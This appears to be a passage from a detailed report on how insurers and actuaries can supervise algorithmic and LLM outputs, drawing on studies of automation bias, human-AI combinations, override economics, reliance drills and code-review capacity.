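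Tests in other fields suggest that this kind of variation differs a lot by task. *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025) gave several LLMs the same prompt five times, asking for statistical models of how people choose between options. The quality of these models varied from run to run, though the ranking of the LLMs stayed broadly the same. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) used exam questions about a method of managing software projects, and accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points over five runs. But repeating the questions did not remove the LLMs' weaknesses on certain topics and with restrictive wording.

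Small changes to a prompt can expose instability that repeated runs miss. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked LLMs to select important genes from experimental data. Each LLM gave similar answers when the prompt stayed the same, but slight changes in emphasis often produced a very different selection. In one comparison, the selections from two similar prompts had an overlap score of 1.00 for Claude, 0.85 for ChatGPT and only 0.15 for Gemini. Gene selection differs greatly from insurance work, so these figures do not predict how an LLM would do on claims or applications, but an insurer could run the same test cheaply on its own prompts.

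Individual results can also vary between runs when the average is stable, as in Soleimani's repeated run. This may not matter to an insurer that needs only the average. But suppose an LLM scores life insurance applicants from 1 to 10, and the insurer declines anyone who scores above 6. If an applicant gets 6 on one run and 7 on the next, the insurer's decision depends on which run it used, even if the average score for all applicants stays the same.

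The insurer can reduce this variation by using the same prompt and model version for every applicant. Applicants with the same medical history are then more likely to get the same result, which is fairer and easier to audit. But if the prompt doesn't include a question about smoking, the insurer will leave that out for everyone, and running the model again will repeat the omission.

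## How well people catch an algorithm's mistakes

If an algorithm makes the same mistake on every run, something else has to find it, and insurers usually rely on a person. The fourth premise of the case for supervision is that a competent reviewer can find such mistakes at acceptable cost. The strongest evidence against this premise began to appear long before modern machine learning, in studies that compared experts with simple statistical formulas.

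### Experts and formulas

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of forecasting outcomes such as whether a patient will recover. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts of the case, while in statistical prediction, a fixed formula combines them. Psychologists often call statistical prediction "actuarial judgement". In the university lecture *Evidence-based decision making*, Mata (2026) describes it as applying predefined rules to data from past cases, so the decision-maker's momentary state has no influence.

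Actuaries use "actuarial judgement" to mean almost the opposite of what psychologists mean by it. If an actuary raises a formula's reserve because a court has just changed the rules, actuaries would call that actuarial judgement, while psychologists would call it clinical judgement.

Formulas usually do at least as well as experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of predictions about human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the experts were close behind, level or ahead.

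Lending is closer to insurance than medicine is. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) studied 140,000 car loan applications that a lender randomly assigned to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit, with higher interest rates but a 6.8% lower default rate. According to the published version of the paper, people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complex ones.

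This is awkward for insurers, which often send complex cases to a person, as in the American Academy of Actuaries' process for setting rates. But the gap was also wider where the underwriters had more reason to pursue goals other than the lender's profit, so their incentives, rather than their ability, may explain some of it.

The usual reply, which Meehl himself discussed, is that a person may know a rare fact that the formula lacks. A formula might correctly give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor broke a leg that morning can make a better prediction. Likewise, a formula might price insurance for a warehouse from its age, size and location, but an underwriter who visits might discover that the sprinklers don't work.

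The reply is sound, but it justifies an override only when the reviewer has such a fact. Suppose a formula correctly classifies 80 of 100 claims as honest or fraudulent, and a claims handler correctly classifies 70. They disagree on 30 claims, and the formula is right on 20 of those and the handler on 10. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70% if the handler overrides the formula on all 30, but rises to 90% if the handler overrides it only on the 10 where the handler is right.

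A reviewer who is worse than the formula overall can therefore still improve on it, but in this example only if more than half of the overrides are right. Comparing experts with formulas, as Grove and colleagues did, can't show whether reviewers are right that often. The comparison does suggest that reviewers shouldn't override a formula just because they would have given a different answer.

### When the advice is wrong

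Medicine has some of the clearest experiments on automation bias, because researchers often know the correct diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI system's. The first 10 were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

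*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the effect of false alarms. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. The table shows how wrong advice affected the least and most experienced readers in each experiment.

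| Measure | Inexperienced readers | Very experienced readers |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly, with correct advice | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly, with wrong advice | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Harmless scans rated clear, without AI | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Harmless scans rated clear, with a false alarm | 23.3% | 63.3% |

In the earlier reserve example, a review broke even if the reviewer found about 30% of material errors. An actuary who resisted wrong advice only as often as the inexperienced radiologists did would find too few errors to break even, but one who did as well as the very experienced radiologists would find enough. These experiments tested doctors, though, and the rates may not apply to actuaries. Nearly a third of the ratings in the main mammogram set were wrong, far more than an insurer would tolerate from a pricing model. Each percentage for the brain scans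 comes from only 30 readings, so a slight effect on the very experienced readers could have gone undetected.

Human advice can mislead people too. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the participants less accurate whichever label it had. So if an insurer replaces an algorithm with a senior colleague's estimate, the reviewer may still defer too much.

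In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI to the other side of an important 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced a mistake in the other 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the chance of following wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

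Some experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their normal work. Of the nine, those with similarly realistic tasks found much weaker evidence. Several of the others paid online workers to make judgements they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

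Professionals can also have little incentive to check an algorithm's work. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An analyst who has to fill in a form to change one of 500 proposed prices faces a similar deterrent.

A better algorithm can make its reviewers less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs with an AI's help. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), recruiters with the higher-quality AI evaluated the CVs less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

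If actuaries behave the same way, improving a model reduces the value of reviewing it, both because there are fewer errors to find and because the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. In the reserve example, the review had an expected benefit of £60,000. If a better model halves the chance of an error, but the reviewer relaxes and is half as likely to catch one, the expected benefit falls to £15,000, which is less than the review costs. The insurer is still better off with the better model, but it needs either a cheaper check or one that keeps the reviewer's attention.

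Some evidence comes from accounting, where the work is more like an actuary's. In research by Choi and Xie on AI-based accounting software, reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants tended to step in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the software flagged it as uncertain. The data come from firms' everyday work, so the two groups may also have handled different transactions. If the pattern holds for actuaries, a warning on an algorithm's output helps only when the person who sees it knows how to respond.

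*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors, includes a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. A course on the weaknesses of AI might make an actuary suspicious of a £40 million reserve without helping them see what is wrong with it.

Surveys of underwriters measure opinions, which are a poor substitute for error rates. *Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions* (Rosanes) describes a survey of 350 senior commercial underwriters published by hyperexponential, a software company that sells an AI underwriting system. Most said AI had saved them time on administration, but far fewer said it had improved their decisions. An underwriter who never notices an algorithm's mistakes could truthfully give the same answers as one who catches them all.

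### People and AI compared with either alone

To find out whether reviewers do more good than harm, researchers have to compare the performance of a person working with the AI to that of the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

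On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If performance follows a bell curve, the second figure means that the average combination scored at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were 55% accurate, people with AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%.

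*Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that the average hid important differences. Combinations of people and AI tended to lose accuracy on decisions but gain when creating content. When people outperformed the AI on their own, combining the two usually produced a better result than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding people usually made its results worse. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss, which gave some reason to hope that the losses were disappearing.

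Newer evidence does not support that. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, with very little overlap with the earlier experiments. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

The second comparison is less certain because only 54 of the experiments also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. Results varied greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts what would happen in a particular insurer's reserving team. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

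Two medical trials show that how much doctors benefit from AI depends on the task. In a trial of diagnosis from written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez contrasts this with MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial of nearly 106,000 women. It randomly assigned them to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and did 44% less reading.

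The screening system helps a radiologist decide where to look, and the radiologist can then examine that part of the image. A doctor who disagrees with GPT-4's diagnosis has no similarly quick way to check who is right. An algorithm that flags a suspicious invoice for a claims handler resembles the screening system, while one that proposes a reserve for claims that will take ten years to settle is more like GPT-4 in the diagnosis trial. However, MASAI did not test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's results.

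These comparisons also leave out the size of each mistake, which matters a great deal in actuarial work. In the reserve example, 2% of reserves contain a material error, and the reviewer finds 60% of those but wrongly changes 5% of the correct ones. Over 1,000 reserves, the reviewer makes 12 correct overrides and 49 wrong ones. The share of correct reserves falls from 98% to 94.3%, so the reviewer would appear to do harm in an experiment that measured only accuracy. Yet the correct overrides save £60 million, while the wrong ones cost £9.8 million and the reviews cost £20 million, so the insurer gains £30.2 million.

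More generally, and ignoring the cost of the review, an override pays on average if

q > H / (L + H)

where q is the chance that the override is right, L is the loss it avoids if so, and H is the harm it does if not. With L at £5 million and H at £200,000, only about 4% of overrides have to be right. But if charging a driver £50 too little costs the insurer about as much as charging £50 too much, more than half of the overrides have to be right. The results of Vaccaro and colleagues are therefore a stronger argument against reviewing thousands of individual prices than against reviewing a few large reserves.

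### Loss of skill

A reviewer who can find an algorithm's mistakes today may get worse at it after years of relying on the algorithm. The most discussed evidence comes from a 2025 study of endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. According to Sánchez, the rate at which they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in examinations without AI fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% before they began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards.

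The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign some doctors to keep working without AI, so other changes could explain the fall. The later patients may have had fewer growths, for instance, or the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research, not as proof that AI caused the decline. The study also does not establish how long such an effect would last or whether the doctors could recover with practice.

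Even if AI did cause the decline, using it could still be worthwhile. In a separate trial with 685 patients, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was in use. Lost skill matters most when the AI is unavailable or wrong, and supervision is meant to catch the cases where it is wrong. For example, if an actuary's chance of finding a material error fell by a fifth, from 60% to 48%, the expected benefit of the review in the reserve example would fall from £60,000 to £48,000. The benefit would still exceed the cost of the review, but by a much smaller margin.

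The endoscopists were already skilled when they started using AI, but a junior actuary who only reviews models may never become skilled. MIT Sloan raises the same question about accountants who have never worked without AI, and leaves it to future research. PwC's *AI and the insurance workforce* warns that insurers could have staff who struggle to step in when AI makes mistakes, but this is a consultancy's opinion.

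People may need to know the work themselves to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Nelson, the intern who noticed that an AI tool had invented pricing factors, had spent a couple of weeks learning the original workbook. Someone who had seen only the AI's version would have had less to compare it with. The junior accountants who accepted flagged output may also have lacked the knowledge to challenge it.

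On the other hand, spotting a growth on a moving image is a quick visual skill, while an actuary reviewing a reserve can usually take hours, look things up and ask colleagues. Some skills may also be safe to lose. An actuary who can't program a gradient boosting machine can still find out that payments rose because the claims department hired more staff. They do need to know that faster settlement can distort a reserve, but it isn't clear that people have to build models to learn this.

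An insurer with enough trainees could test whether building models teaches people to catch errors better than reviewing models does. It could randomly assign half the trainees to build reserving models for a year and the other half to review finished ones, then ask both groups to find the same planted errors. If the builders found many more, the insurer would have a reason to keep trainees building models that software could produce more cheaply. It should then include that time in the cost of supervision.

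### When overrides help and when they harm

Overrides are most likely to help when the reviewer has information that the algorithm lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model made all the company's lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought loan officers back, partly because it wanted customers whose prospects were harder to judge from data. The model now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then talks to the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

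Across 18,490 loans, the officers' decisions earned the company an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, while following the model would have earned an estimated 12,109. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans, and their worst changes lost much more than their best ones gained.

The average gain is an uncertain estimate, because nobody can observe what the model's loans would have earned. The researchers assumed, among other things, that borrowers would have been as likely to default on those loans as on the ones the officers approved. The officers' loans were also about 27% larger on average, so some of the extra profit came from lending more. The differences between the officers' good and bad changes are more informative, because errors in the estimate are less likely to explain them.

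The officers added more value when their notes recorded things such as the business's prospects, support from the borrower's family or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when they asked for financial details that the model had already processed, or when the borrower had loans from other lenders. Those loans made the case more complex, and people in the car loan experiment also did worst on complex applications. An actuary who learns that a court has changed its rules therefore has a better reason to adjust a reserve than one who reads the same claims data as the algorithm and disagrees with it.

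Chen, Cheng and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) on trade credit, where suppliers let customers pay later. Half of the lenders received more freedom to depart from an automated recommendation, and on average they reduced their credit risk more than the others did. The benefit was greatest for private companies without social media accounts. The automated system probably had less information about these companies.

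Inconsistency in the algorithm's own output is another good reason to check it more closely. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. They varied how much information the people had and whether the people could see the factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. The joint decisions were better than those of the people or the algorithm alone, so the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found on average are avoidable.

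Most of the benefit came from a few cases in which the evaluators corrected a mistake, as Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The evaluators did better when they disagreed with the algorithm because its reasons seemed to contradict each other. Seeing those reasons helped them choose the right cases to disagree on, though it did not make them disagree much more often. In motor insurance, a similar signal might be a model that recommends a high price for a driver while listing a clean record and low mileage as the main factors.

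Too much disagreement made the decisions worse. One cause of such disagreement is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithms even when they perform better than people. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), which Mata describes, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even if it had done better than a person overall. A reserving team might abandon a model after one bad quarter and return to a method with a worse record. Confidence in their own experience can also make people too quick to reject a model. A loan officer at the Chinese company told the researchers, "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model."

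Reviewers can also have their own reasons to change a figure. The loan officers added less value when they came from the same town as the borrower, or when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues and were under pressure to catch up. An underwriter with a sales target has a similar motive to override a high price. In July 2024, the company began to judge its officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, personal ties and targets harmed the officers' decisions less, but algorithm aversion and tiredness harmed them more.

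Tired reviewers make worse overrides. The loan officers added less value during the busiest hours of the day and on working days around national holidays. Chen, Cheng and colleagues cite similar evidence on financial analysts, whose earnings forecasts become less accurate as their work builds up over the day. Insurers should watch for this at the end of a quarter, when actuaries may have to review many reserves in a few days.

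## Designing supervision that finds errors

Reviewers tend to improve on an algorithm when they have information it lacks or can quickly check its answer. Actuarial teams can organise their work to make both more likely. Most ways to do this require few resources, but the evidence for them comes largely from other fields or from practitioners' experience.

### Writing down a rough answer first

Before opening the algorithm's output, the actuary writes down the question, the decision that depends on it, anything that has changed in the business, and a rough answer. They also decide how far the output can differ from the rough answer before it needs an explanation. In the earlier motor example, the insurer expects 20,000 claims at an average of £5,000, so the rough answer is £100 million. Suppose the actuary sets a tolerance of 10% and the algorithm projects £120 million. The actuary calls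 the claims department and learns that it is settling claims faster.

This practice mainly helps when work starts from the wrong problem. It would not help an actuary who made the rough estimate by doubling first-year payments, because the algorithm's estimate has the same flaw.

The order matters because people give more weight to what they see first. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came first, and much less when people had already read some reviews. Making their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's might protect actuaries in a similar way, though the study did not test that.

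*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people answered a reasoning puzzle and then saw an AI give a different answer. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. If one person had a 50% chance of switching, someone one point more confident would have about a 37% chance.

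This held after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right, so confident people were resisting good advice as well as bad. The analysis was unplanned and used a small sample. An actuary should therefore treat a large gap as a reason to investigate, not as a reason to keep the rough figure.

### Splitting the work into parts

*AI Meets AW (Actuarial Wisdom)*, Dave Ingram's article in The Actuary magazine, sorts users of AI into four "lanes". The first group uses it as a search engine, the second for emails and summaries, and the third as a partner that drafts memos and discusses ideas. The fourth treats it as a powerful tool with limits. When actuaries in this last group use AI for programming, they break the project into small elements, code each separately, then join them, so they stay in charge of the design.

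*Control, Collaboration, Augmentation* (Ingram and Yeung, 2026) describes three ways for an actuary to work with AI. In control, the actuary supervises the AI like a trainee who is told, "Do step 1 and come back to me." In collaboration, the actuary and the AI each take the steps that suit them. In augmentation, the actuary does the work and the AI comments on it like a mentor. The paper adds a fourth mode, direction, in which the actuary sets the process in advance instead of asking afterwards what process the AI followed.

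Shane Leib offers a third scheme in the May 2026 bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute. AI works freely on low-risk tasks such as formatting change logs, and under close human review on tasks such as prototyping calculations. For assumptions and other matters of judgement, it only cross-checks a person's work. Leib's scheme is the most useful of the three for planning reviews, because it is based on how easily work can be checked and how much damage a mistake would do. All three schemes come from professional experience, and none is presented with test results.

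Splitting a task helps because the team can test some parts against known answers. Testing the faulty pricing formula described earlier on a policy already priced by hand would reveal the error. In the capital example, the team could separately test the model's prediction of how many customers would leave after a four-point rise in interest rates. Splitting therefore helps with unchecked recommendations and some missing scenarios. But even if every part passes, the whole result can still answer the wrong question, so someone also has to compare it with the written problem.

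Software teams have inspected code in small units for decades. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes inspections in which a team reads only about 100 lines per session, because longer sessions find a smaller share of the errors. A software engineer finds about 40% to 60% of errors on average, while a round of team inspection usually finds 60% to 80%, probably in part because several people read the code.

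Showing an AI's work in steps has had mixed results. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that it could help people when a task was hard and the AI's advice was misleading. But it could also cause under-reliance, because people who made a mistake at an intermediate step could lose trust in good advice.

### Comparing with a simpler model

An actuary can run a simpler method alongside the algorithm and investigate any large difference. In the same bulletin, Yulia Nechay and Ben Zickel of the firm PredicTri suggest that reserving teams keep their established process and run machine learning on the same data as a second opinion. If the two results agree, the team can be more confident and may need less review. If they differ, the cause may be a hidden assumption, a data fault or a change in the business. Nechay and Zickel give no test results for this approach.

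Agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence that a reserve is correct if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose 2% of an algorithm's reserves contain a material error, and the comparison flags 80% of these along with 10% of the correct reserves. About 0.45% of the reserves that pass are wrong. In the earlier reserve example, a £20,000 review was no longer worth its cost once the error rate fell to about 1%, so the insurer could skip it for reserves that pass.

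But suppose half of the errors affect both methods, for example because both use the same incomplete data feed, and the comparison never flags those errors. About 1.3% of the reserves that pass would then be wrong, though the review would still be worthwhile. The second method should therefore use different information where possible, as GEICO's consultants did.

The simpler model can be a single line of arithmetic. In the capital example, multiplying the withdrawals after a four-point rise by the fall in bond prices would have shown that the substitute model's estimate was far too low. The practice can expose a missing scenario as well as a wrongly chosen problem, but only if someone thinks of the scenario.

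### Comparing forecasts with results

Poon Affat (2026), in *Actuarial Mindsets for Leading in the AI Era*, reports that an expert panel wanted continuous validation and monitoring to replace the habit of running a model once. To do this, the actuary records each forecast and its likely range before the results arrive, then checks the results against them.

The difficulty in reserving, as Nechay and Zickel point out, is that the insurer learns the true cost only years later. It can compare nearer forecasts, such as next quarter's payments, but small biases take a long time to show. Suppose payments vary around an accurate forecast with a standard deviation of £1 million, and the model's forecasts are on average £0.5 million too low. The average gap reaches two standard errors only after

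n = (2 × £1 million ÷ £0.5 million)² = 16 quarters

or four years. A bias of £2 million would typically reach that level in the first quarter.

Actuaries can test a model without waiting for new results by hiding the later part of past data from it and checking how well it forecasts that part. This can reveal a poor method, but not a change that has yet to reach the data. Comparing the work with actual results can also show that it addressed the wrong problem or made a faulty recommendation. It rarely exposes a missing extreme scenario, because the event usually hasn't happened.

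### Escalating doubtful cases

Dave Dillon, also in the May bulletin, recommends that actuarial leaders set escalation paths and stop rules that define when to require an extra review, return to an earlier version, or limit a tool's use. For example, an insurer might send an application to an underwriter whenever a necessary fact is missing. It might also escalate a capital figure when interest rates move beyond the range in the model's training data, and stop automatic pricing if more than 2% of a monthly sample is wrong. These rules address unchecked recommendations, and the interest rate rule also addresses missing scenarios.

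The best evidence on escalation in insurance comes from a prototype by Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*. The prototype decides whether to accept or reject a small business's application for insurance, or refer it to a person. Three LLM agents share the work:

1. The first compares the application with the underwriting rules. It accepts clear passes, rejects clear violations and sends on anything uncertain.
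2. The second works out what is missing, then searches the rules or outside data for it. If a decisive fact is unavailable, it marks the case for a person.
3. The third combines facts where necessary and returns its reasoning to the first agent for a decision.

One application describes a 12,000-square-foot market that uses half its space to sell groceries. The rules allow less than 5,000 square feet for groceries, so the system has to calculate that the market uses 6,000 and reject the application. If neither the application nor the outside data gives the area, the system should refer the case.

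The researchers created 635 synthetic applications, 127 of each type in the table, and people checked the expected decisions. The table shows the share of correct decisions when both systems used OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Application | One LLM | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the rules | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| Openly breaks one rule | 84.3% | 81.9% |
| Requires combining facts | 70.1% | 78.0% |
| Lacks a fact that outside data supply | 80.3% | 88.2% |
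| Lacks a fact that no source supplies | 56.7% | 84.3% |
| All | 77.6% | 86.5% |

The three agents had their largest advantage over the single LLM on the 127 applications that should have been referred, getting 107 right compared with 72. The design of the process mattered more than the choice of model. Even with the older and cheaper GPT-4o mini, the three agents scored 85.1%, well above GPT-5.2 working alone. Giving a single LLM relevant extracts from the rules did not help, and it scored 76.9%.

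Real applications have more variables and conflicting evidence than these. Richardson and colleagues also want such a system to record the data and rules it used, the reason for each escalation, and any human override. The experiment did not test this record-keeping or measure how well underwriters handled the referred cases, but an insurer could use the records to find out how often overrides were right.

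### Sampling what nobody reviewed

The system escalates an application only if it detects a problem. The three agents made the wrong decision on 23 of the 127 applications that openly broke a rule. If they accepted any of these 23 outright, no underwriter would see those applications.

An insurer can estimate how often mistakes pass without review by having someone check a random sample of the unreviewed outputs. If it checks 300 of 10,000 automatic decisions and finds 6 mistakes, the estimated error rate is 2%, or about 200 mistakes in total, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 430. If that is too many, the insurer can tighten the escalation rules or stop using the system.

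Aurigemma and Panko distinguish this kind of audit, which judges how well a process is working, from an inspection that tries to find every error. Sampling corrects only the mistakes in the sample. Sampling mainly addresses unchecked recommendations, but it can also reveal that the algorithm is solving the wrong problem if the checker considers the purpose of the work. In the care-management programme, for example, that would have meant checking patients' health as well as their costs.

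The sample should include more of the decisions that could cause large losses. A simple random sample of motor claims would contain very few serious injuries, although a mistake on one could cost more than hundreds of mistakes on broken windscreens.

### Durkin's proposals

Tom Durkin, in *A human in the loop* (November 2026), argues that putting a person somewhere in the process isn't enough. Asking that person to check everything creates an impossible workload, and asking them only to approve recommendations risks rubber-stamping. Durkin, who heads insurance consulting at LCP, bases the proposals on professional experience and gives no figures.

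Durkin first wants insurers to match review to risk. They should ask how reliable the output has to be, what happens if it is wrong, how easily someone could detect an error, and how widely people will use the AI. The last three questions resemble the inputs to the earlier rule for when a review pays. The rule can also help a team that has too little time. Suppose it has 40 hours to divide between these reviews:

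| Output | Expected benefit of review | Hours needed | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing model | £30,000 | 10 | £3,000 |
| Reserve | £60,000 | 30 | £2,000 |
| Internal report | £500 | 2 | £250 |

The team should review the pricing model and the reserve, and leave the report.

Durkin's second proposal is to use AI to build components that actuaries can test thoroughly and then reuse within set limits. If AI wrote a new model for each of 12 tasks and each model took three days to review, the reviews would take 36 days. If a shared component took 10 days to test and each use of it took half a day to check, the testing and checks would take 16 days. However, a mistake in the component would affect all 12 tasks, so the first review has to be more thorough than any of the reviews it replaces. Each later check also has to confirm that the component suits the new problem.

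Reviewers also need the right information, tools and training, and the time and authority to disagree. Durkin suggests that an AI system could point out an unusual claims pattern, offer alternative assumptions and show the effect of each. The actuary could then concentrate on judging those assumptions without going through the whole model, but must be free to reject them all. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, says that staff need the authority, incentives and support to override an AI system. The trade credit experiment in the previous section gives some support for granting that authority, since lenders with more freedom to depart from a recommendation reduced their risk more.

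Finally, Durkin wants insurers to test the review process, perhaps by checking whether reviewers spot known errors. Durkin also worries that actuaries who mostly review AI-built models will lose the ability to challenge them. Repeating the test each year could show whether that is happening.

### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, describe how an organisation could run such tests on people who use AI. An actuarial team could adapt their procedure as follows:

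1. Choose mistakes that matter and that a competent reviewer should be able to find, such as a missing month of claims.
2. Decide how to keep them out of real decisions, for instance by using a copy of last quarter's work.
3. Insert them, give the work to the reviewers under normal deadlines, and record what they find and which correct figures they wrongly change.
4. Remove every planted mistake and confirm that none has reached a reserve or price.
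5. Explain the results to the reviewers and change the training or the process where necessary.

Suppose a team plants 20 errors. Its reviewers find 14 of them and also 7 real errors that nobody had known about. The calculation is:

- detection rate: 14 ÷ 20 = 70%
- estimated number of real errors: 7 ÷ 0.70 = 10
- estimated number missed: 10 − 7 = 3

With only 20 planted errors, luck has a large effect on the result. The true detection rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88% (the 95% confidence interval). The reviewers would have missed about one real error at 88% and about eight at 46%. Finding 70 of 100 planted errors would narrow the range to between about 60% and 79%.

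Even the small test can be enough to decide whether a review is worthwhile. In the earlier reserve example, reviewers had to find about 30% of material errors for the review to be worth its cost, and the whole range from 46% to 88% is above that. If they had found only 10 of the 20 errors, the range would have been about 27% to 73%, which includes 30%, so the team would have needed a larger test.

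The calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. Aurigemma and Panko explain that this may be false because people who plant errors tend to choose ones that are simple to define, and may not think of some kinds that occur naturally. Their study therefore used 97 natural errors, which students had made in 44 spreadsheets while forecasting a company's income.

Other students found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%, which is similar to the rates in experiments with planted errors. They found 69% of execution errors, in which someone has the right plan but enters it wrongly, but only 48% of planning errors, in which the plan itself is wrong. Planning errors made up 84% of the classified errors. Actuaries might do better than students, but an actuary who starts from the wrong problem is also making a planning error.

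This difference could distort the team's estimate. If the team had planted only typing mistakes, but its real errors were planning errors, which reviewers find 48% of the time, the 7 they found would suggest about 15 real errors, with 8 missed. A better test would use mistakes the insurer has made, including solving the wrong problem and leaving out scenarios as well as faulty formulas. The settlement test suggested earlier for LLMs would cover solving the wrong problem.

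Two people reviewing the same work independently can provide another estimate of the number of errors, without any planted errors. If one finds 8 errors and the other 6, and 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. Together they have found 10, so about 2 remain. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors.

Hunter and colleagues warn that tests can also make staff anxious, lead them to reject too much good advice afterwards, or prompt them to avoid the tests by using AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. A surprise test during normal work is more realistic than an announced exercise, but riskier. They compare their proposed tests to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff, but don't report a trial of the tests. The ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, also lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately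 misleading information as an option.

### When models arrive faster than people can review them

Durkin says that AI can produce in minutes a model that takes days to review properly. If so, planted-error tests may only confirm that reviewers with too little time miss many errors. Software companies have already faced this problem.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that told its developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. People had reviewed 89% of changes and left written comments on about 39%, but these shares fell to 68% and 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

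Quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers who adopted AI did not have a larger share of their work reversed. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects. They may be even less informative about actuarial work, where mistakes can take much longer to show.

Other evidence also suggests that people review less of the work as automation grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of changes from the heaviest users of automation. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that the growing volume of code could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. At least one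 company, StrongDM, has instructed its AI agents that humans must not review code.

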